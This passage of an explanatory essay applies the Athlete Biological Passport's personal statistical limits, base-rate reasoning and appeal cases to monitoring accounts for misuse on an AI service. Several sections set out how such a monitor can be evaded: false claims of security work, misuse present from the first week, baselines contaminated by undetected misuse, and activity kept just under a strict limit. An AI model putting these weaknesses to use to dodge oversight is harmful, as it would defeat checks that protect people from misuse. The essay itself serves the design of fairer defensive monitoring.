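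Sometimes the model can infer which group an athlete belongs to. Sottas and colleagues explain that athletes don't need a test for the gene variant that lowers the testosterone/epitestosterone ratio. The athlete's own ratios, combined with how common the variant is in different parts of the world, make one group much more probable than the other.

An AI service could likewise use different starting values for private users, software companies and security firms. But users can lie about their group much more easily than athletes can lie to a testing authority about their age, since anyone can tick a box that says "security research". If the starting average for security firms were 25, with the same T and S as before, a new account in that group would have an upper limit of 38.8 instead of 23.8. A false claim could therefore raise a user's limit by 15 points, so the service should check the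 claim before granting the higher limit.

### The 2007 trial with EPO

The blood version of the model had its first substantial test in a trial published in 2007. The researchers followed 32 healthy men for two months. Sixteen received EPO at one of two doses, eight received a placebo and eight received nothing. To imitate athletes who stayed below the common haematocrit limit, they cut the dose as haematocrit rose and gave salt water once it passed 50%. They took 510 blood samples, 178 from the men on EPO. To measure false positives, they added samples from 22 elite endurance athletes and 47 amateurs, which brought the number of undoped samples to 1,039.

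At a specificity of 99.9%, a population limit on haemoglobin flagged 3 of the 178 samples from men on EPO. The adaptive model flagged up to about 33, and it did better still with a score that combines seven blood values.

That is a big improvement on a very poor rule, but the model still caught only 33 of the 178 samples (19%) from men who were taking EPO. Some of the samples it missed may have come from the first days, before haemoglobin had time to rise. Each man also gave several samples, so the chance of catching him at least once was presumably higher than 19%. The specificity is less certain than it looks, because 1,039 clean samples should produce only about one false positive at that level, which is too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 500.

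The same publication illustrates the limits with two elite athletes. For a 28-year-old woman in an endurance sport, the upper limit on haemoglobin began at 168 g/L and would fall to 142 after a very large number of tests. For a man who sometimes trained in the mountains, the model set a higher limit for tests at altitude and a lower one for the rest. His final limit was 182 without altitude in the model and 171 with it. Accounting for a known innocent cause can therefore make the limit stricter, because the model no longer treats the resulting variation as unexplained.

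### Testing the whole series

The passport software compares each new reading with its own limit, and also calculates how unusual the whole series is. In the convicted cyclist's chart, coloured bars beside the readings show this second result.

A series of readings can be suspicious even when no single reading is. Suppose the next ten readings for the rider with an accepted range of 123–150 g/L and a usual level of 136 alternate between 128 and 144, as they might if the rider kept starting and stopping a drug. All ten are well inside the limits, but each is 8 g/L from the usual level, or 1.6 times the spread of 5. The squares of these ten multiples sum to 25.6. For a clean rider with that spread, the sum would average 10 and would exceed 25 in fewer than one series in 150.

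This test detects excessive variation and would miss a rise to a new, steady level. Berthelot and colleagues used a method that looks for such shifts. It compares the average of every run of consecutive readings with the average of the remaining readings, and keeps the largest difference relative to the spread. They set it to flag 5% of normal series.

In the cyclists, it flagged 36% of the series for IGF-1, a blood protein that rises with growth hormone. A test for a single outlying reading flagged 5.0% for the same marker, the rate expected from chance alone. For ferritin, which reflects the body's iron stores, the figures were 27% and 5.0%. For haemoglobin, the rates were much closer, at 9.8% and 7.8%.

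Training, diet and illness can all cause a lasting shift in IGF-1, and Berthelot and colleagues had no information about any of them, so their result doesn't mean that a third of the cyclists were doping. The method is evidently much better at finding shifts, but it can't identify their cause. An AI service that used it would also flag customers who had only changed projects.

In a later trial of real doping, 11 volunteers received transfusions of their own stored blood. The passport's own series test identified three of them from haemoglobin and four from the OFF-score, with no false positives. The best combination of tests, on single readings and on whole series, reached a sensitivity of 82%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the two kinds of test catch different people.

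### Several markers at once

The standard model also treats each marker separately, although some markers carry much the same information. Deliu and Liseo (2022), in *Enhancing the fight against doping*, found a correlation of 0.95 between haemoglobin and haematocrit in non-athletes.

Suppose the same correlation holds within one athlete. A haemoglobin reading one standard deviation above its usual level is unremarkable, and so is a haematocrit reading one standard deviation below its usual level, but both in the same sample would be extraordinary. With that correlation, the gap between the two, measured in standard deviations, normally varies by only about 0.3, and here it is 2. The sample would pass separate limits on each measure but fail a joint limit. The most likely explanation would be a laboratory error.

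Eleftheriou and colleagues built a joint model for the steroid passport. They fitted it to 1,433 normal urine samples from 100 athletes and tested it on 2,966 samples from another 129. All the models in this comparison used limits that should flag 5% of normal samples.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, testosterone/epitestosterone only | 32% | 85% | 15% |
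| Joint model, five ratios | 44% | 87% | 29% |
| Joint model, six steroids and five ratios | 55% | 73% | 20% |

The version with five ratios was better than the earlier model on all three measures. Adding the six steroid concentrations increased the sensitivity further, but it also raised the share of normal samples that the model flagged from 13% to 27%.

The sensitivity figures measure agreement with earlier passport flags more than success at catching dopers. Of the 327 samples that the models were supposed to flag, only 52 were confirmed doping. The other 275 had exceeded the athlete's personal limits, but further tests found no offence. Every model in the table also flagged at least 13% of normal samples, when it should have flagged 5%. One reason may be that all 129 test athletes had at least one unusual sample in their profile.

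Masillo and colleagues report much better figures for a joint model of haemoglobin and the OFF-score, which flagged 85–86% of doped readings with 4.0–4.5% false positives. But their limits were the same for all athletes of a given sex and age, regardless of the athlete's own history. The test was also easy, because the doped readings came from court rulings and the researchers tried to select those that the courts had described as atypical. The false positive rate was zero for men's readings and 8–9% for women's.

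For an AI account, two natural markers would be the total number of requests and the number of suspicious ones. Both rise together in a busy week at a security firm. If the suspicious requests double while the total stays flat, each number may be within its own limit, but the combination is unusual. However, each added marker requires more history. The joint test that Berthelot and colleagues use, which relies only on the athlete's own readings, needs at least two more readings than markers.

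### Assumptions that fail for accounts

The adaptive model treats an athlete's readings as independent, meaning that a high reading today does not make a high reading next time more likely. This is roughly true in sport because the tests are far apart. The footballers gave blood every six months, and nearly all the cyclists' samples were at least six days apart. Even so, Berthelot and colleagues list correlation between samples taken close together as a limitation, and Masillo and colleagues expect it to occur in practice.

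On an AI service, an account's weekly scores are almost certain to be correlated, because people work on the same thing for weeks. Suppose that an account's score varies by only 1 from week to week within a project, and the first project lasts ten weeks and averages 6. A model will estimate the account's spread at about 1 and set the upper limit at about 9.3. If the user then begins an equally innocent project that averages 9, the chance of a flag in its first week is about 40%, rather than the intended 0.1%. Taking readings daily would not help, since seventy days in one project give no information about the next. The limit has to reflect the spread between projects, which a service can estimate only from accounts that have been through several.

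Eleftheriou and colleagues automatically leave flagged readings out of the baseline, so that an abnormal value can't loosen the limits that follow. In sport a departure is usually temporary, but an account's new level may be permanent. Suppose the account that averaged 6, with a spread of 2 and a limit of 12.6, moves permanently to a score of 15. If the service leaves flagged readings out, it will flag the account every week from then on. If it includes them, the flags will stop after five weeks, whether or not the new activity is honest. It is probably best to hold flagged readings back until a reviewer has cleared them, though slow increases that never raise a flag will still enter the baseline.

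The model also treats a person's spread as constant, but the spread of a percentage depends on the number of requests used to calculate it. For an account at 6%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point in a week with 500 requests and about 5 points in a week with 20. In the week with 20 requests, three suspicious ones make a score of 15%, which is above the limit of 12.6%. Chance alone would push the score over the limit in about 11% of such weeks. The calculation can easily correct for this by using a larger S for weeks with fewer requests. Without the correction, the limit would mostly flag people who had made few requests that week, for example because they had been on holiday.

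The hardest assumption to repair is that the starting values and the first readings are unaffected by doping or misuse. Anti-doping researchers can take starting values from people they have good reason to think are clean, such as the 164 healthy volunteers in the study by Eleftheriou and colleagues. An AI service has no such group and would have to use its own traffic, including any misuse it has failed to detect.

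How much this matters depends on the base rate. Suppose misusers average a score of 60. If they make up 0.1% of accounts, they raise the first limit only from 23.8 to 24.7. If they make up 10%, they increase the population's average and spread enough to raise the first limit to 63, which a typical misuser no longer exceeds. A service could reduce the problem by using medians and similar measures that a minority of extreme accounts can't move far, or by taking starting values only from customers whose identity and business it has checked.

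The model also cannot detect an account that has misused the service from its first week. An athlete who was already taking EPO when the passport began will often show signs of it after stopping, because the OFF-score then rises. But a misuser whose score stays at 20 produces a steady series. In the example, such an account starts below the new-account limit of 23.8, and after ten weeks its own limit is 26.2. Adding a second limit to flag unusually low scores would reveal the account if the misuse later stopped, though it would also flag everyone who finished a security project.

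## Setting the alarm level

The only number left to choose in the formula for a personal limit is z, which sets the specificity. In the earlier example, an AI account's weekly misuse score averaged 6 over ten weeks, with a spread of 2. Suppose that misuse then raises the average to 13.

| Specificity per reading | Upper limit | Chance of a flag in one week of misuse | Chance of at least one false flag in a year of honest weeks |
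|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11.0 | 84% | 41% |
| 99.9% | 12.6 | 58% | 5% |
| 99.98% | 13.5 | 40% | 1% |

The best row depends on how common misuse is and on what the service does after a flag.

### The passport's two levels

WADA's *International Standard for Results Management* (2021) sets the level at 99% for single readings. The software also tests up to the last five readings as a series, at a level of 99.9%. One good reason for the stricter level is that consecutive five-reading series share four readings, so a single odd value could otherwise cause several flags.

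Only the primary markers can raise a flag. In the blood module, these are haemoglobin and the OFF-score. An unusual reticulocyte percentage, though not enough to raise a flag, may still prompt the laboratory to test the sample for EPO.

From 1 January 2027, an unusual series of readings will no longer raise an automatic flag for expert review. Under WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management*, the unit that manages the passport will decide whether to send the series to an expert, while a single reading outside the 99% range will still force a review. The change will reduce the number of reviews, but experts may not see a pattern that no single reading shows. An expert may still conclude that an athlete doped when no reading has raised a flag, but must then judge doping "highly likely" and an innocent cause "highly unlikely". After a flag, one of the two judgements can be weaker.

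### Many tests of the same person

A specificity of 99% applies to one reading. If readings are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n readings is

1 − specificityⁿ

Ten tests at 99% specificity give a clean athlete a 10% chance of at least one false flag. National Law Review describes a passport with 51 valid blood samples from just under ten years, which would make the chance 40%. The real figure is somewhat higher because haemoglobin and the OFF-score have separate limits, but less than double because haemoglobin is part of the OFF-score and both often give false flags on the same sample.

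*Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence*, which defends an athlete in a contested case, reports that 2 of the athlete's 43 valid haemoglobin readings fell outside the personal limits. About 7% of clean athletes with 43 readings would have two or more outside by chance. One of the two readings followed a legal blood donation. Excluding it leaves one, and about 35% of clean athletes would have at least one. The number of outlying haemoglobin readings is therefore weak evidence of doping, but this doesn't settle the case, because experts also judge the shape of the whole profile.

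Astolfi and colleagues followed ten cyclists for a year, and none of the 120 samples fell outside the limits. This also offers only limited reassurance, because the result fits a false-flag rate of 1% quite well. At 99%, they should have seen about one false flag per marker, and they had a 30% chance of seeing none.

WADA applies the same 99% specificity to an athlete's fiftieth test as to the first. This is tolerable when athletes give a few samples a year, but an AI service can take readings every day. Even at 99.9% specificity, daily readings would give an honest user's account a 31% chance of a false flag within a year. The service could instead choose what yearly risk it accepts and calculate the specificity each reading needs. For a yearly risk of 1%, weekly readings each need a specificity of about 99.98%, as the last row of the table shows.

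Repetition also helps detection. At 99.98%, the limit flags the misusing account in only 40% of weeks, but over three weeks of misuse the chance of at least one flag is about 78%. A strict level therefore reduces detection less for misuse that lasts for weeks than for misuse that is over in a day. In real traffic, both true and false flags would cluster more than these figures suggest, because an account's scores are similar from week to week. Fewer honest users would be flagged, but those who were would be flagged several times.

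### How common blood doping is

The value of a flag depends on how common doping is, and official test results are a poor guide to that. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020) reports that fewer than 2% of official tests give a positive or atypical result, partly because the tests miss many dopers. Based on anonymous questionnaires at two competitions in 2011, an estimated 39–62% of athletes had used some form of doping.

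Sottas, Robinson and colleagues (2011), in *Prevalence of Blood Doping in Samples Collected from Elite Track and Field*, estimated the share of doped samples without identifying the dopers. They illustrate the method with haemoglobin, which averages 146 g/L in clean male endurance athletes, with a standard deviation of 9. About 4 athletes in 200 should therefore exceed 164 g/L. If 30 do, about 26 of them, or 13% of the 200, have high values for some other reason. Illnesses that raise haemoglobin this much are rare, so doping is the main explanation, although nobody can tell which 26 athletes these are.

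For the real estimate, they calculated a score from seven blood values for each of 7,289 samples, taken from 2,737 track and field athletes between 2001 and 2009. They plotted the share of samples below each score and compared this curve with the one expected if nobody doped. The largest gap between the curves gave a minimum estimate of 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12–16%. A second method, which assumed micro-dosing (small, frequent doses) with EPO, also gave 14%.

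The estimate varied widely between groups. It was 18% in endurance events and 3% in the others. Among the countries with the most samples, it ranged from 1% for one country's women to 48% for another country's men, though the interval for the 48% estimate was wide (35–63%).

These are shares of samples, and the share of athletes could be higher or lower. Testers returned more often to athletes with abnormal values, which raises these shares. But athletes who dope for part of the year give normal samples the rest of the time, which lowers them. In one suspicious passport in the study, at least 4 of the 11 tests were normal.

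Faiss and colleagues avoided the first problem by using one sample from every athlete at the 2011 and 2013 World Championships, 3,683 in all. They estimated that 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping in 2011 and 15% in 2013, a difference that chance could explain. These estimates are close to the earlier 18%, which suggests that targeted testing had not distorted that figure much. But both studies used the same method, so an error in the assumed clean curve could affect both. The organisers of the 2011 championships also announced the testing beforehand, which may have deterred some athletes from doping.

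### What a flag is worth

The share of flags that are right follows from the base rate b:

b × sensitivity ÷ (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

Suppose that 14% of 1,000 athletes are doping, and that one round of tests has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 70 of the 140 dopers and about 9 of the 860 clean athletes, so 89% of the flags are correct. The next table applies the same test at the base rates estimated for different groups.

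| Base rate | Correct flags per 1,000 athletes | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 9.9 | 34% |
| 3% | 15 | 9.7 | 61% |
| 14% | 70 | 8.6 | 89% |
| 48% | 240 | 5.2 | 98% |

The 50% is a guess between two measurements. In the 2007 trial, the adaptive model caught about 19% of the samples from men on EPO. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* reports that two evaluators who judged whole passports each picked out 91.3% of the cyclists on EPO, if "suspicious" verdicts count as hits. Their specificity was 100% and 95.8%, a difference of one cyclist on placebo. With so few clean cyclists, that trial can't show whether the true specificity is 99%. This uncertainty matters because at a specificity of 95.8% and a base rate of 14%, only 78% of the evaluators' positive verdicts would be right.

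Now suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an AI service has 100 million accounts, that 1 in 10,000 is misusing it, and that its limits have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. The limits flag 8,000 of the 10,000 misusers and about 100,000 innocent accounts, so only about 7% of the flags are correct.

This monitor is much better than the test in the sports example. It is 800 times as likely to flag a misuser as an innocent account (80% against 0.1%), while the sports test is only 50 times as likely to flag a doper as a clean athlete (50% against 1%). But the low base rate of misuse outweighs this advantage. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught every misuser, only 9% of its flags would be correct.

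To match the 89% in sport, the service would have to cut its false flags from 100,000 to about 1,000, which requires a specificity of 99.999%. For the account in the first table, that would raise the limit to 15.0 and lower the chance of a flag in a week of misuse from 58% to 15%. The service would also struggle to confirm this specificity, because 95% confidence would require about 300,000 readings from accounts it knew to be innocent, even if none of those readings were flagged.

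Repeated readings add to the false flags. With weekly readings at 99.9%, about 5 million innocent accounts would get at least one false flag in a year, compared with 10,000 misusers. If the service removed the misusers it caught and new ones didn't replace them, misusers would make up a smaller share of accounts, and later flags would be even less likely to be correct.

A percentage attached to a flag can therefore mislead. Dragčević and colleagues list a scale on which 99.8–99.9% means "practically proved doping". If that figure is the specificity, as 99% is in WADA's rules, the label is too strong. A reading that only 1 clean athlete in 1,000 would produce is strong evidence where doping is common, but in the AI example, where misuse is rare, a flag at the same level is wrong 93% of the time.

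The base rate of 1 in 10,000 would be hard to measure. The method used in athletics has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, which is 200 times that rate, and it requires a clean population for comparison.

### Matching the response to the level

A service can use more than one alarm level. WADA's rules already vary the response after a flag, and the Athletics Integrity Unit's *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP) Explained* states that "there is no such thing as 'failing the ABP'". If the first expert rates a passport "suspicious", the athlete faces targeted tests. If the expert rates it "likely doping", two more experts review it, and all three must agree before the case goes further.

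A loose alarm level makes sense where a flag leads only to closer monitoring. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* lists one such use, selecting athletes for direct drug tests, among the original purposes of WADA's passport. Suppose the AI service lowers its specificity to 99% and its sensitivity rises to 90%. It would then watch 9,000 misusers and about a million innocent accounts more closely. The base rate among the watched accounts would be about 1 in 110 instead of 1 in 10,000, which would make later checks on them far more informative.

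Closer monitoring would put a million honest users under extra scrutiny, and the service might keep their messages for longer. Taking more readings also makes another false flag more likely for each of them. The monitoring is easier to defend if software does it and it ends after a fixed time.

Human review needs a stricter level, mainly because of the time it takes. If a review takes ten minutes, the 108,000 flags at 99.9% would take 18,000 hours, or a week's work for 450 people. The workload in sport is much smaller. Astolfi and colleagues put the number of passport blood samples at more than 30,000 a year, so a 1% rate produces only about 300 false flags per marker. However, a strict level leaves more room for misuse just below the limit.

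A service should probably require a second, independent signal before imposing any penalty. When an athlete's testosterone/epitestosterone ratio is too high, the laboratory runs an isotope test, which can distinguish manufactured testosterone from the body's own. A positive result is enough for a case without expert review of the passport. For an AI account, the second signal could be a login through servers that banned accounts have used, or the owner of an API key confirming that the traffic isn't theirs.

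Suppose that 70% of misusers show such a signal and only 1% of innocent accounts do. Of the 108,000 flagged accounts, 5,600 misusers and about 1,000 innocent accounts would remain, so 85% of the remaining flags would be right. But this works only if the two signals produce false alarms for different reasons. A security firm's honest work might raise both its harm score and its use of hacking tools. If 20% of the falsely flagged accounts showed the second signal, only 22% of the remaining flags would be right. Agreement among three passport experts is limited in a similar way, because they all judge the same data. The rule would also miss the 30% of flagged misusers who, in this example, leave no second trace.

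A temporary measure can apply until stronger evidence arrives. Sottas and colleagues proposed briefly withdrawing athletes with unnatural values from competition while experts looked for the cause. This is milder than a ban, though an innocent athlete could still miss an Olympic final. An AI service could temporarily block only the type of task that caused the flag, which would harm an honest customer less than closing the account.

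The severity of the harm is a strong reason to vary the level. If a review costs $10 and stopping a spammer prevents $100 of harm, reviews pay for themselves when at least 1 flag in 10 is right. If stopping an extortion campaign prevents $100,000 of harm, 1 in 10,000 is enough. The service has to apply this test to the flags that a looser level adds. Moving from 99.9% to 99% in the example adds 1,000 correct flags and 900,000 false ones, so catching each extra misuser costs about $9,000 in reviews, which would be worth paying to stop extortion but not spam.

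The most serious misuse is probably also the rarest. If only 100 of the 100 million accounts belonged to people who wanted help with a weapon, a level of 99% would produce about 11,000 false flags for every correct one. A loose level is practical for such cases only if honest accounts almost never raise the marker. The severity of the suspected misuse justifies reviewing an account sooner, but not banning it on weak evidence.

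The simplest rule is to rank accounts by how far they exceed their limits and review as many as the staff can handle. The workload stays fixed, and the service doesn't need to know the exact specificity, which is hard to estimate so far out in the tail. But the effective alarm level then depends on how other accounts behave, so an account that would be reviewed in a quiet week might not be in a busy one. After a new model is released, for example, thousands of honest accounts may change their behaviour at once and push real misuse down the list. A service could reduce this risk by reserving some reviewers for the most serious kinds of harm, so that a surge in suspected spam would not delay a case of suspected extortion.

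## Reviewing a flag: innocent explanations, decisions and appeals

When a testing body or an AI service flags a reading, somebody has to work out why it is unusual. Researchers have measured most of the innocent causes in sport, and an athlete's declarations and race calendar often show whether one of them applies. An AI service usually has much less information about the people behind its accounts.

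### Innocent causes in sport

*Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* (Krumm and Faiss, 2021) reviewed 82 studies of how doping and other factors change the passport's blood markers. The table gives some of the largest changes. A dash means the study gave no figure.

| Cause | Haemoglobin | Reticulocytes | OFF-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO (highest figures, from different studies) | +10% | +135% | +18% |
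| Cycling at 50 °C | +16% | – | – |
| Six days of simulated stage racing | −13% | no clear change | – |
| A week with training load raised by about 250% | −6% | +15% | −16% |
| Three to four weeks' training at 2,130 m or higher, a week after returning | no clear change | −34% | +22% |
| Giving blood (two studies) | −12% | +27% | – |

Exercise in extreme heat raised haemoglobin more than EPO did, though the study had only five participants. The effect comes from lost plasma and is short-lived, so athletes have to wait after training before giving a sample.

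Altitude is harder to deal with. The body makes more red cells in thin air and fewer after returning to sea level. This is why the swimmers in the table had few reticulocytes and a high OFF-score a week after their camp, the same pattern as a cyclist who has just stopped taking EPO. Giving blood resembles doping even more closely, because an athlete who stores blood for a later transfusion loses it in the same way as a donor. In one study of withdrawal for transfusion, haemoglobin fell by 14%, compared with 12% after an ordinary donation. A reviewer can't tell the two apart from the readings but can check a donor centre's records.

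Illness can also change an athlete's blood values. Astolfi and colleagues dropped one of the 12 cyclists they first recruited because a medical condition was affecting the rider's blood.

Even so, Krumm and Faiss judged the personal limits "rather robust" against these causes. Many of the changes are brief, and most of the exercise effects lower haemoglobin, whereas EPO raises it. Athletes also declare the main causes when they give the sample. The forms that Astolfi and colleagues describe cover altitude, medication in the past week, saunas in the past two hours, recent stage racing and any blood loss in the past three months. Athletes fill them in before anyone knows the result, so they can't easily invent an explanation that fits the numbers, though they can still prepare one in advance. The physiologist Carsten Lundby has warned that athletes can use an altitude camp as an excuse for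 the effects of a transfusion, according to Goldschmidt in *Demystifying the Athlete Biological Passport*.

### Correcting the limits for a known cause

Including altitude in the model lowered the final haemoglobin limit from 182 to 171 g/L for the man who sometimes trained in the mountains. For his fourth test, taken above 2,000 metres, it raised the limit from 175 to 189 g/L. The correction therefore reduced the risk of a false flag at altitude and made doping easier to detect the rest of the time.

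It worked because the testers knew where he had been. Testers have to estimate plasma volume, however, and the estimate can be wrong.

*Yearly intrasubject variability of hematological biomarkers in elite athletes* (2024) reports on 20 elite cross-country skiers and 20 moderately trained people who gave blood every month for a year. The passport software raised 12 flags. Chance alone should produce between five and ten, given about 480 samples, two markers per sample and a 1% error rate, so 12 is not far above that. The researchers then estimated each person's plasma volume from eight other substances in the blood and adjusted the limits to account for it. This correction removed 6 of the 12 flags but created 19 new ones, for a total of 25.

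The likely reason is error in the estimates. If the model wrongly estimates that plasma volume has increased, it lowers the limits, and a normal reading may then exceed the upper one. The correction had worked well for stage races and for three weeks of simulated altitude, where plasma volume changes a lot and for a known reason. The real changes over an ordinary year are smaller, so errors probably make up more of the correction.

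Krumm, Lewis and colleagues (2025) tried again with the same 40 people in *Estimation of Plasma Volume by Machine Learning*. Their model uses only the standard blood count plus sex, age, height and weight. Adjusting each person's limits for the estimated change in plasma volume accounted for 6 of the 8 haemoglobin flags and added none. This is surprisingly good, given that the estimates had a correlation of only about 0.4 with measured plasma volume. The correction may have worked partly because it was cautious. It applied 28% of the estimated plasma change to men's limits and 42% to women's, so an estimated 10% fall in a man's plasma volume raised his limits by only 2.8%.

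A more serious problem with the new model is that haemoglobin influences the plasma estimate more than any other measurement, so a high haemoglobin reading tends to raise the limit it is judged against. EPO also raises haemoglobin, so doping could raise the limit too. The trial shows that the correction can excuse innocent athletes, but not whether it would also excuse dopers, because all 40 people were presumably clean.

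An AI service could easily repeat this mistake. If it excused a jump in suspicious requests because the user seems to have taken up security research, and its only evidence of the research was those same requests, it would excuse most hackers. The evidence for an innocent explanation has to come from somewhere other than the marker that raised the flag.

### Innocent changes on an AI service

Most innocent changes in how people use AI have a harmful counterpart that looks much the same in the scores.

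| Innocent change | Misuse that looks similar | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| New job or course | Stolen account | The old devices and some of the old topics continue |
| Move to a newly released model | Bulk copying of the new model | Whether the requests stay varied and serve a visible purpose |
| Switch from chat to an automated agent | Automated attack | Who owns the systems that the agent contacts |
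| Colleagues sharing an account | Resold access | Whether the users work for one organisation |
| Security research | Hacking | Permission from the owner of the tested system |

Little of this evidence is in the scores, and some isn't in the service's logs. A service has three main ways to allow for innocent changes before or during a review, and each has a drawback.

#### Declared and verified use

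The nearest equivalent of an altitude declaration is a customer's notice of planned work. For example, a web developer's misuse score might average 6 with a spread of 2, except in one week in five, when the developer audits a client's security and the average is 20. If the service mixes all the weeks together, the account has an average of 8.8 and a spread of 5.9, which puts the 99.9% limit at about 27. If the developer declares the audits, the limit is about 12 in ordinary weeks and 26 in audit weeks, so, as with altitude, the declaration makes the limit stricter most of the time. A thief who pushed the score to 20 in an ordinary week would exceed the limit for that week but would have stayed under the mixed limit.

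Users can lie, so the service has to check what they say. In a verified-use programme, a customer proves its identity and line of work, and the service then permits tasks that it would normally block or flag. Suppose checking a security firm takes two hours, and the firm would otherwise cause one false flag a week that takes ten minutes to review. After 12 weeks, the check has saved as much time as it took. An established firm can pass such a check easily, but students and independent researchers may have no company papers to show and would be left with the strict limits. A verified account is also more valuable to a thief. The exemption should therefore cover only the declared kind of work, and the service should keep a baseline for the account's other activity.

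#### Comparison with similar accounts

When a company replaces its chat users with an automated agent, its own past is no longer a useful comparison, but the service can compare it with other accounts that use agents. Suppose those accounts average 20, with a between-account spread of 4 and a within-account spread of 2. The company's limit is then 33.8, and if its own average is also 20, the limit would approach 26.2 only after a long new history. The account is in effect new again, so for some weeks the service loses most of the advantage of a personal limit. The comparison group may also contain undetected misusers. Because an account's behaviour determines its group, an attacker who automates an operation may be compared with other heavy users of automation.

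#### Removing shifts common to all accounts

If scores rise across the service in the week of a model release, the service can subtract the average rise from every account's score. This takes little effort and requires no information from users, but it works properly only when the release affects all accounts equally.

Suppose accounts' scores average 6, with a standard deviation of 2 and a limit of 12.6, and a release raises the scores of half the accounts by 6 points. Without a correction, an innocent account in the affected half has a 38% chance of a flag that week. Subtracting the average rise of 3 points from every score cuts that chance to about 4%. But it also makes misuse harder to detect in the unaffected accounts. If misuse raises the average score of one of them to 13, the correction lowers its chance of a flag from 58% to 10%.

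The service has an advantage over sport here because it knows which model handled each request. It can keep a separate baseline for each model and doesn't need to estimate who switched. A new baseline will contain little data at first, but that is a smaller problem than a wrong correction.

### From a flag to a charge

No correction removes every innocent flag, so in sport people make the decision. A passport management unit receives the flag and sends the athlete's record, with no name attached, to an expert. Goldschmidt lists four possible verdicts: normal, suspicious, likely doping and likely medical condition. If the case goes to a panel of three experts, they can ask for information such as the athlete's competition schedule.

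The athlete is told of the case and given a chance to explain the readings only if all three experts agree. The experts then assess the explanation, again without knowing the athlete's name. If they still agree that doping is highly likely, the sports body brings a charge. At the hearing, it has to prove doping to the tribunal's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard higher than a balance of probabilities and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

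Formally, the athlete doesn't have to prove anything, but one tribunal warned that a player without "any cogent explanation" risks a guilty verdict. In another case, the arbitrator treated the experts' "highly likely" as equivalent to comfortable satisfaction, so the outcome depends heavily on the three experts' opinion.

In a small test, Krumm and colleagues gave four passport experts 20 profiles and told them that some might come from studies of EPO or transfusions. All the profiles came from people presumed clean. The experts were more suspicious of profiles that seemed more complicated (a correlation of 0.80). Unusual readings may have caused both impressions, but the result suggests that reviewers could mistake their own confusion for evidence of guilt. That would be unfair to people with complicated lives, and an AI account with several projects and users would look very complicated.

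The experts also found it somewhat more useful to see the plasma estimate beside the readings than to see corrected limits. They rated the estimate's effect on their judgement at 5.4 out of 10 and that of the corrected limits at 4.1. This is a reason for an AI service to tell reviewers that a new model came out that week, or that the customer had declared an audit, as well as adjusting the limit.

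AI companies could also adopt the passport's blinded review. Reviewers have to read some requests, but they seldom need the customer's name or country to judge them. A company could mix cases with known answers into the queue to measure how often its reviewers wrongly find misuse.

### Passport cases on appeal

An athlete or a sports body that loses a case can usually appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne. In an early test of the passport, an Italian tribunal cleared the Italian cyclist Franco Pellizotti of a passport charge in 2010, and the International Cycling Union appealed. In March 2011, CAS accepted the passport as reliable evidence and imposed a two-year ban.

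Pellizotti and another Italian rider, Pietro Caucchioli, objected to the experts' double role. *Evidence in Anti-Doping at the Intersection of Science & Law* explains that the three experts who recommended proceedings had also been among the nine who first reported the case as abnormal. The objection failed for both riders, but it was reasonable, because people who have already called a profile abnormal may be slow to change their minds. The current procedure has the same weakness, since the first expert stays on the panel of three and the same three assess the athlete's explanation.

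The British cyclist Jonathan Tiernan-Locke objected in 2014 that only one of his five samples was abnormal, and that it was the first, taken before his passport contained any history. The panel rejected the argument because later readings can show that an earlier one was abnormal for that athlete.

AI services could use this reasoning to catch some unusual early readings that the model misses at first. Suppose a new account scores 22 in its first week, just under the limit of 23.8 for new accounts, and then averages 6 for ten weeks. Those later weeks give a limit of 12.6, and the first week's score is far above it. A service that retested early readings after a few months would notice this, though any harm might be long past by then.

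The best-known passport charge to fail concerned Simona Halep, a former world number one in tennis, whose passport held the 51 valid samples mentioned earlier. In September 2023 an independent tribunal banned her for four years, finding that a positive test for roxadustat, a drug that increases red-cell production, and irregularities in her passport were separate violations. Halep blamed the positive test on a contaminated supplement and the irregularities on blood loss during surgery and a break from training. The three passport experts were highly confident that there was no innocent explanation. Each side called four experts at the hearing, and Goldschmidt notes that some of them held opposite opinions.

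In March 2024 CAS cut the ban to nine months and dismissed the passport charge. The judges considered a blood sample, given privately by Halep before her surgery, that the first tribunal had set aside. They also noted her public statement that she would not compete again that year. Both made the alleged doping less plausible. The decisive evidence therefore came from outside the monitoring programme. The three experts' agreement could not make up for information that all of them lacked.

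The Czech Olympic Committee's arbitration body cleared the Czech cyclist Roman Kreuziger in September 2014, and the appeal to CAS ended in June 2015 without a ruling, after new information became available. *Evidence in Anti-Doping at the Intersection of Science & Law* identifies the inversion fallacy in the Czech decision. This is the error of confusing the chance that a clean athlete would have such readings with the chance that an athlete with such readings is clean. As the base-rate calculation showed, the two figures can be very different. Reviewers of flagged AI accounts could make the same error if their screen showed "99.9%" beside an account.

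Goldschmidt cites reports of about 500 athletes charged on passport data alone between 2008 and 2021, and of more than 180 sanctions. The two figures come from different sources, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the number of athletes cleared. Sport had only a few dozen such cases a year, so experts could argue them at length.

### How AI companies review accounts

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar sequence on a far larger scale. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation. Trained staff look at the content, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern over time, then dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or find a violation. If the violation is serious enough, the company aims to revoke access immediately. The user can then appeal.

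An athlete can explain the readings before being charged, but a banned user first gets to explain after losing the account. The need for speed is a good reason to ban first when someone is in the middle of an attack, but a weaker one when the only evidence is a departure from the account's own past, which often has an innocent cause. For those flags, the service could instead limit the unusual kind of task and ask the owner about it. An honest owner would sometimes report a stolen key. The main drawback is that asking would alert a misuser to the investigation.

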